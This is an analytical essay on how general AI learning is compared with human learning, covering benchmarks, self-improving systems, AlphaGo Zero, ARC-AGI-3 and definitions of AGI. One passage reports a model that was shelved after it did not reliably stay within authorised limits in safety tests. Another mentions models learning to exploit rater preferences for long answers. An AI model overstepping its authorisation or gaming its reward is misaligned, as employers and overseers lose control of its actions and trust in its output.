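If variety makes a learner broad, training data could in principle include every pattern a computer can produce. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried a limited version of this, hoping to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that no computer can run. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. In theory, a large enough network trained on enough of this data would approach the ideal.

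Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a rough benchmark that used the programs that generated the sequences, even though the networks never saw those programs. The training also slightly improved the transformers' accuracy on 15 unfamiliar algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. But the transformers had trained on sequences of up to 256 symbols, and their skill did not carry over to sequences of 1,024. In at least one other test, the LSTMs did better than the transformers on longer sequences, although the transformers had usually done better at the original length.

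Random programs are also an inefficient source of useful patterns. Some program in this language prints the works of Shakespeare, but if all seven instructions are equally likely, any particular 100-instruction program comes up about once in $3 \times 10^{84}$ attempts. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that human text better matches the tasks people care about. They suggest mixing the two kinds of data and choosing programs that are more relevant to people, but that choice again depends on human judgement about which problems matter.

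Synthetic data has been more useful when designed for one type of problem. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, is a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, each generated from a random network of causes and effects. Given a real table, such as patients' test results with some diagnoses missing, it fills in the gaps without further training. On small tables, it did better in about three seconds than the best conventional methods did after four hours of tuning. But it was designed for at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, so it couldn't process the activity of 20,000 genes in a tumour unless someone first shortened the list.

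Other networks learn from records of nature that people can collect but can't read unaided. Protein language models train on the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as ordinary language models train on text. In 2025 the company EvolutionaryScale reported that its model ESM3 had designed a working fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58 per cent identical to that of the nearest known fluorescent protein. No biologist could have written that sequence by intuition. But these models also reflect their data. In 2024 Frances Ding and Jacob Steinhardt found that they gave higher probabilities to proteins from species that are well represented in the databases, whatever the protein. This bias could spoil designs meant to have the properties of proteins from species that appear less often.

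Weather provides a cleaner test, because researchers can remove events from the record. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather data and in 2023 outperformed the leading conventional forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained a different network, FourCastNet, after deleting every tropical cyclone of categories 3 to 5 from its data. It couldn't forecast category 5 storms by extrapolating from weaker ones, and badly underestimated them. When they deleted the strong storms from only one ocean basin, however, the network had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned about such storms from other basins.

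Related learning methods produce very different abilities when trained on text, tables and proteins, which supports Pope's claim about data. These systems also find patterns that no person can see directly, further evidence that human ability isn't a limit on what is possible. But each system is far narrower than a person, and its designers chose the data to make it good at one thing. A network trained on proteins, for example, can't forecast rain.

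### Marks of the training distribution

Language models learn from far broader data, but they still do better on problems that resemble what they have read. Developers train them mainly to guess the next word of internet text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted from this that a model would do worse when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text, even if the task had nothing to do with probability.

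One test used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97 per cent if the result was a probable sentence and 53 per cent if it wasn't.

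GPT-4 had trouble with unusual tasks even when they were no harder than common ones. For example, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times as common online as one that shifts each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but it decoded the 12-place version of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the formula used 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

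McCoy and colleagues compare these failures to human back pain, which some biologists attribute to walking upright on a skeleton that evolved for four legs, and to the appetite for fatty food that evolved when such food was scarce. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's argument about people. A model's training text is its ancestral environment, and it still affects how the model does other work. If the comparison is fair, a machine that learns from human writing is still specialised and has a bias of its own.

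#### What reasoning training changed

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Reasoning training had considerably reduced the effect of familiarity but had not removed it. On the cipher, o1 scored 92 per cent for the most probable answers and 47 per cent for the least probable. It handled rare versions of a task much better than earlier models did. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word (99.9 per cent) almost as well as from the first (100 per cent). But it used far more reasoning steps for the rare version, and on harder sorting tests it did worse in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

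Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give a mathematical reason why such gaps can persist in a model that is excellent on average. Suppose that a certain opening appears in one training sequence in a billion. A model that guesses at random for the next million yes-or-no symbols after that opening loses at most a million bits there. Averaged over all its training, the loss is a thousandth of a bit, so there is almost nothing to gain from fixing the problem. More generally, let $w$ be a task's share of the training data and $\eta$ the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the best possible. Then the extra error on that task can be as large as

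$$\text{a constant} \times \frac{\eta}{w}$$

while the extra error averaged over all tasks stays proportional to $\eta$. The proof shows that a model this bad at a rare task can exist, not that ordinary training produces one. It also implies a remedy. If no task is more than $C$ times as common in use as it was in training, the bound grows only about in proportion to $C$, so developers can protect an important rare task by adding examples of it.

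Later studies found that language models perform unevenly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning in small models trained from scratch became brittle when the task, length or format differed from the training data. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models could judge grammar in sentences with very rare words. On one kind of passive sentence, their yes-or-no accuracy fell from 91 to 76 per cent, though the drop was sometimes much smaller with other constructions or another scoring method. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 96 per cent on standard probability exercises and 59 per cent on counterintuitive ones. People also find counterintuitive probability hard, so this gap alone doesn't show that the models are narrower than people.

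#### Eighty problems in strange languages

Programming languages that hardly anyone uses allow a more direct test of how models handle the unfamiliar. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models the same 80 exercises in Python and in five deliberately awkward languages. Brainfuck, the most common of the five, has only eight commands, which mostly move along a strip of memory cells and add or subtract one. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, lists over 300 times as many projects for Python as for Brainfuck. The top models solved every exercise in Python, but none solved more than about 11 per cent in any of the awkward languages. Giving the models three worked examples raised the average by less than one percentage point.

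The inventors of these languages made them hard to use, and a human Python programmer would struggle with them too, so unfamiliarity isn't the only possible cause. But the result seemed to show that the models' programming skill depended heavily on having seen a language many times.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let AI agents save files, run their programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers to each problem (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck. It had solved at most five in the earlier study, which allowed no more than five rounds of correction. It mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, though nobody had suggested this. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6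 fell from 64 to 27.

This supports both Pope and Yudkowsky. The agents coped with an unfamiliar language by experimenting and by turning it into something they knew, which is how Pope says people reprogram themselves. But they didn't become as well adapted to Brainfuck as to Python, which the more general mind Yudkowsky describes would have done, and they still did much worse when they had to write Brainfuck directly.

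The researchers also tried giving the strategy to weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems in Brainfuck with or without written advice to build a generator and test its parts. A small library of working helper code, with no solutions to the problems, raised its score to 64. The same library raised the score of the weakest agent, Haiku 4.5, only from 4 to 7. Having tools to carry out a good strategy was evidently much more useful than knowing the strategy, but only for agents already good enough to use the tools.

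### Culture as training data

People have passed on tools and methods in a similar way for much longer. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that humans owe their dominance less to individual intelligence than to knowledge that builds up as each generation learns from the last. In the terms of this dispute, culture is a large and improving set of training data, and evolution made people unusually ready to learn from it.

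Several of his examples are capable adults who lacked the right data. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating large amounts of nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people knew how to prepare safely. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to build kayaks. The group went without kayaks for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to build them. Their brains hadn't changed, so they must have lost and regained the skill because the data changed.

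Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues reproduced part of this in a laboratory in 2014. Volunteers copied a picture using unfamiliar image-editing software, then passed on instructions to the next volunteers in a chain of ten "generations". Some could learn from five people in the previous generation and others from only one. By the last generation, the least skilled member of the five-teacher group did better than the most skilled member of the one-teacher group. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that people's abilities depend partly on how many others they can learn from.

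Schooling also affects IQ scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people in 2018 and estimated that each extra year raises scores by about one to five points. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from better general reasoning and how much from particular skills that help on the tests.

Practice does much less for basic capacities such as working memory. Companies have sold exercises that they claim expand it. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed 87 publications on such training. People got better at the exercises and at similar ones, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at reasoning, reading or arithmetic. If people learn from examples in anything like the way Kirsch and colleagues found that networks do, a small working memory limits how good a learning method they can acquire, however varied their education.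 That is an analogy, though, and the brain can also use long-term memory.

The human brain's speed is also fixed, and each person has to learn a culture from the beginning. A trained language model has absorbed much of that culture's written record, and developers can copy the model in minutes, while educating another person takes twenty years.

### A learner that can change itself

Yudkowsky's self-reprogramming mind would change its own program as well as look for better data. As software, it would have several kinds of access to itself that people don't have to their own brains.

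| What could change | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Learned connections | Gradually, through experience | Training or direct editing, with the option of restoring an earlier version |
| Learning rule | Hardly at all, apart from drugs and similar influences | Any part of the training code |
| Memory for the current task | A few items, plus notes | Longer inputs and more hardware |
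| Speed | Roughly fixed | Faster chips |
| Copies | None | Many, each of which can try a different change |

Copies may be the most useful of these, because a system can test a risky change on one copy and discard it if it fails, which people can't do when they experiment on themselves. But access to the weights isn't much help unless the system can identify which of them to change, out of billions. Similarly, a surgeon who could adjust any synapse wouldn't know which ones to adjust to make a patient better at chess.

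This may be why many of the methods on Pope's list had worked poorly by 2023. One of them was the learned optimiser, a network that replaces the usual rule for updating another network's weights. Training the most ambitious one, Google's VeLO, took the equivalent of more than 4,000 months on one of the company's AI chips. When an independent group tested it in 2023, it still needed tuning for each problem and was no faster than standard methods. That supports Pope, although in-context learning is also a learned way of learning, and it emerged from ordinary training without anyone designing it.

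#### Models that update their own weights

Researchers have since made some self-modification work. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT published SEAL, a language model that writes its own training material. Given a passage, it produces notes, trains on them and answers questions without the passage in view. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that lead to better answers. It answered 47 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained only on the passage. SEAL mainly improved its data, and it still used the usual rule to update its weights. It also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

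Networks that keep learning have long been known to forget, and they can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 picture-sorting tasks in a row. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent near the beginning to 77 per cent by the end, about what a much simpler network achieves. Regularly resetting a few of the least-used units largely prevented the decline. People also forget, and they learn some things less easily with age, but they don't lose most of their ability to learn after 2,000 tasks. So the human learning process, despite its fixed rules, still seemed better than standard deep learning at continual learning.

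Agents can also rewrite the software around a model. Jenny Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) repeatedly edited its own code, such as its tools for viewing and changing files, and kept the versions that did well. Its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model inside stayed the same, so this resembles a person developing a better workflow more than a better brain. In the same year, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to speed up part of Gemini's training process, which cut the training time by 1 per cent. That is self-improvement of a sort, but it didn't make the learner more general.

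#### AI research by AI

By 2026 the laboratories were measuring AI's share of their own research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

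An independent test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and the company figures come from people who know the systems well but have an interest in the outcome. Together, the test and the figures suggest that AI was doing a large and fast-growing share of the work of improving AI, while people still contributed much of the judgement about what to try and which results to believe.

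Yudkowsky described a mind that would redesign itself in the middle of a problem. AI systems that help to design their successors don't yet do this, because the redesign happens between one model and the next and involves many people and a great deal of computation. The difference would matter less if the cycle became very short. The laboratories' figures measure how much work the systems do, not whether the resulting models can learn a wider range of things, so an AI researcher that only made training cheaper would score well on them. If it discovered a way for models to learn continually without forgetting, it would change the learning process itself, which reading, conversation and experiment have never done for people.

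## Where AI systems pass human performance and where they fall short

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a piece of text can be much harder than writing it. He therefore rejected the idea that language models, which learn mostly from human writing, can at best match the people who wrote it.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97. A model predicting what comes after "8,633" has to find the factors, which can take two dozen trial divisions. An ordinary computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no known method would let it recover them from their product within a human lifetime.

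Ordinary text can be harder to predict than to write. A scientist copies the results of an experiment from a notebook, while a model predicting the report has to infer them. An author may spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word. Even predicting someone's mistakes takes more knowledge than making them. No person comes close to predicting text perfectly, so training continues to reward improvement well beyond the human level.

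Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that this task is harder than being a human, and several commenters objected. The difficulty of a task depends on how well someone has to do it. For instance, a brain predicts the signals from its own eyes, and people get by even though nobody does this perfectly either. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the weaker claim that human ability isn't enough to do the training task perfectly. That claim is true, but we can't infer from it how far any particular network will get.

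Predicting what people do also differs from performing well. If half of all players blunder in a certain chess position, a perfect predictor of their moves gives the blunder a probability of one half. A program that picks its moves with those probabilities blunders as often as they do.

### Better than their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version of this. A model that exactly reproduces a mixture of experts earns the average of their scores, so it can't beat the best of them. It can do better if it favours the answers it thinks most likely. Programmers control this with a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

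$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose players find the right move 40 per cent of the time and make each of ten different blunders 6 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also finds the right move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 82 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. The effect is similar to a majority vote among the players.

To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on games from the website Lichess. The training text contained only each game's moves and result, not the rules of chess. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, an ordinary level of play and the rating Lichess gives every new player. Most of the improvement came from much better choices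 in a small number of positions.

The chess model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Sampling at a low temperature works like a vote among the players, which helps only when they make different mistakes. If 60 per cent of players make the same mistake and 40 per cent avoid it, a model that has learned those frequencies will make the mistake 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1. In common positions, moves in the dataset of players up to 1500 were less varied than those in the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the failure, though a comparison of three datasets can't establish it.

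In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 writers who each had only a fifth of the facts right and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because about 20 writers agreed on each right answer while the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives.

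A model can also gain from specialists. If lawyers write about law more often than other people do, the model mostly learns what lawyers believe about law. It may also combine facts that no single writer knew all of. If one person knows where an inventor was born and another knows which river runs through that town, the model could name the river at the inventor's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues found that all of these gains depend on the writers being varied enough.

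Learning from people doesn't limit a model to the level of any one person. But a vote can't produce a move that none of the voters would consider, and Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest example of a system that went beyond human knowledge is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human examples, starting with only the rules. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. DeepMind's earlier system, AlphaGo, learned from human games before practising against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero the following year in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

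Its network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. Before it moves, the program explores possible continuations 1,600 times, spending most of this effort on moves that look promising. This lookahead takes about 0.4 seconds and produces a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, which usually favour better moves than the network's first impression. The program plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner, $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

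$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term improves the network's estimate of who is winning. The second brings its initial move probabilities closer to the results of the lookahead, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the next lookahead stronger, which gives the network a better target to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Master had the same algorithm and architecture but also used human data.

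The researchers also trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to predict experts' moves. This imitating network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the system's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", and the comparison with the imitating network supports this explanation for Go.

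AlphaGo Zero's play was much more impressive than its learning efficiency. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times as many in three days. It also depended heavily on lookahead. Without it, the network had a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program, and was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

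#### Why the scorekeeper matters

Yudkowsky argued in his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, that machines might acquire general problem-solving ability in a way similar to how AlphaGo Zero learned Go. He wrote that human civilisation "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since there were no aliens to learn from. This is a good argument against treating human knowledge as a limit on what is possible, but civilisation learned from slower and less clear feedback than AlphaGo Zero did. A farmer who tries a new crop may wait a year for the result, and bad weather may hide whether the idea was good. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second, and the rules of Go determined each result exactly.

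Tests can score the programs that reasoning models write during training, and a computer can also check every step of a proof in a formal language. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that current reasoning models can automate work in a subject if the underlying model knows enough about it and exact feedback is available. To score a company's strategy or a history essay, developers have to use human opinions or another model's judgement. If those ratings favour long answers too much, the model will learn to write long answers.

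Automatic checks can be wrong too. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent of these problems had checks that rejected correct solutions.

### People as the top of the scale

ARC-AGI-3, the test that the foundation's paper introduced, measures how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and in later ones the player must combine what they learned in earlier ones.

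For each level, the score compares the agent's number of actions, $a$, with a human number, $h$. Ten members of the public try every game. The foundation ranks those who completed the level by how many actions they took, and $h$ comes from a player around the middle of that ranking. The formula squares the ratio, so an agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25 per cent and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. *VISTA* (2026), which describes an AI agent for such games, writes the level score as

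$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The equation in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132 per cent on a single level, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115 per cent. Later levels count for more towards the score for the whole game, which can't exceed 100 per cent.

An agent can therefore earn a little credit for beating people on a level, but only to offset worse results elsewhere in the same game. In a game with five levels, an agent with the maximum score on the first four could use about 20 per cent more actions than the human baseline on the last and still get 100 per cent overall. An agent that used half as many actions as people on every level would get the same score, so *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions.

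The foundation says people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. In many games, six or more did. The other players' failures don't lower the human baseline. The score also doesn't account for how long an agent thinks, how much computation it uses or how much data it was trained on, all of which matter under Chollet's own idea of intelligence as efficient learning.

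#### From 0.50 to 62.7 per cent

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest official score, 0.50 per cent. The foundation stops a run after about five times as many actions as a typical person needs, and a model that completes a level just within that limit scores about 4 per cent for it. Opus 4.6 must therefore have failed to complete most levels.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on its standard harness, the software that sends a model the game's images, keeps a record and passes on its moves. Astra could have earned that score by finishing every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline, or by matching people in some games and failing others.

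On the same day, the foundation gave Astra a score of 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's record of the game. The 37-point gap comes from the surrounding software, not from progress over time, and the higher score can't fairly be compared with those of models that ran on the standard harness. The foundation had already seen a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored zero by itself on one variant of a game and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had built. The same harness didn't help it at all on another game.

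The 99.9 per cent is still legitimate evidence of what the model can do with a suitable record of events, and people normally remember a game without special equipment. But the scale can't show whether the complete system, the model and its record together, was slightly better than people or far better.

Newer research doesn't extend this series. *Schema* (2026) evaluates its agent on the 25 public games, which the foundation made easier than the 110 hidden ones and never uses for official scores. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separated two kinds of results: those from systems that play hidden games for nine hours on a single graphics chip without internet access, and those from leading models that play public games with no time limit. We can infer little about one group from the other's scores.

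The rapid rise may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. On the older ARC tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' correct colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it, which suggests that it had trained on such material. The foundation tried to prevent this by keeping most of the new games secret and making them unlike the public ones. But a company could still generate thousands of its own grid games for training.

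The games are also better suited to people than they may appear. Their designers avoided words and cultural symbols but built in objects that persist, simple physics and characters that seem to pursue goals. Infants come to expect these things early, and the same expectations helped adult players in Dubey and colleagues' game. A model may receive the same screen as a list of 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning, whereas the foundation cites its harness results as evidence that perception isn't the obstacle. If perception does matter, a version that moved every cell to a random but fixed position might favour machines.

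### An uneven profile

AI performance has changed fastest in mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems from many specialities. The best AI score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. Hardly any mathematician could do that across so many fields. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with formal proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

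AI systems have also passed experts in at least one area where performance can't be scored exactly. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The paper is a preprint, and persuading someone is different from being right, but the result suggests that human performance is not a ceiling for AI in work that depends on understanding people.

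Results for coding are more mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent. Somebody still has to decide what to build and whether it is ready, and writing code faster does little to help with those decisions.

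#### Working alone

The research organisation METR measures AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

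Succeeding half the time isn't enough for work that nobody checks. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every hour, its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours would be

$$2^{-t/H}$$

where $H$ is its time horizon. With a horizon of 16 hours, it would complete 71 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 18 per cent of forty-hour tasks. For 99 per cent reliability, the task could last only about 14 minutes. This model is crude, because agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but it explains how the same system can do two days' work and still need supervision.

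However good an AI system is at the work, an employer can't leave it alone for a week unless it also reliably stays within the limits of what it is authorised to do. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within such limits.

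#### Learning and moving

The sample efficiency of AI systems depends on whether their earlier training is counted. Within an ARC-AGI-3 game, the best systems now need almost as few actions as people. But they have already trained on perhaps 250,000 times as many words as a person meets before adulthood, according to an estimate from the Dwarkesh Podcast. Someone who wants an assistant to learn a new program this afternoon can ignore that training, but it matters a great deal where few examples exist, as with a rare disease.

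AI's physical skills are also uneven. In 2025 Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with human driving in the same areas, and reported about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. But driving involves only a few controls, and Waymo chooses where its cars operate. Housework is less predictable. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. An adult would expect to manage this at the first attempt. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens in unfamiliar homes, but they made frequent mistakes. Robots have probably improved since then.

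### Which people, and which tasks?

Any overall verdict on a profile like this needs a rule for combining strengths and weaknesses. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, based on a long-established classification of human test results, and score each out of 10.

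| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

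The separate scores are useful because they show what a system lacks. GPT-5 had no way to keep learning from its experience, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points overall could still have a kind of amnesia. The total doesn't show these gaps, or any ability above the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so solving nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems a year later could not add any points.

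In Nature in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued instead that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They said it is unfair to demand expertise in everything from a machine, because no person has it. In their view, general intelligence requires breadth and sufficient depth, but not perfection or a human-like way of working. Part of their evidence was a test in which people chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a human, and judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time.

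One serious weakness doesn't rule out general intelligence. The young people with early damage to the hippocampus could not reliably remember their day, but nobody would deny that they were generally intelligent. But they would have had great difficulty in most jobs without help. Calling an AI system "human-level" can therefore be fair and still mislead an employer who expects it to do whatever a new colleague could. Goldfeder and colleagues object that language alone isn't enough for intelligence, and reject Hendrycks's definition because it treats human breadth as generality.

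A single total would hide less if all abilities rose and fell together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one underlying score could explain 92 per cent of the variation in four test results among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived. AI abilities may be becoming more specialised, but the later figure is based on only four models. An earlier analysis of 591 models found 66 per cent. Even if abilities were perfectly correlated, a model could still be far better at mathematics than at remembering what happened last week.

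Whether an AI system passes human performance depends on which humans it is compared with. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that "human" could mean the best person at each task, a random or average person, or humanity as a whole. Language models store more facts than any individual knows, but most of those facts came from humanity. Company descriptions of AGI also differ in which tasks they cover. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", while Microsoft describes the common view of AGI as matching people at all tasks. A very uneven system could meet OpenAI's standard without ever matching people at everything.

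Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because there is no agreed set of tasks. He measures generality as average performance over a specified distribution of tasks, with limits on time, memory and other resources. If an AI system succeeded at 95 per cent of mathematics problems and 20 per cent of household jobs, while a person succeeded at 30 and 95 per cent, the system would have the higher average only if mathematics made up more than about 54 per cent of the tasks.

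Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify the tasks and resources. That is a good reason to distrust unqualified claims, but we can still compare AI systems with people on specific tasks. For example, we can ask whether a system writes a given kind of program more reliably than a typical professional who has a week to do it. The answer doesn't depend on how much anyone values other tasks, such as housework.
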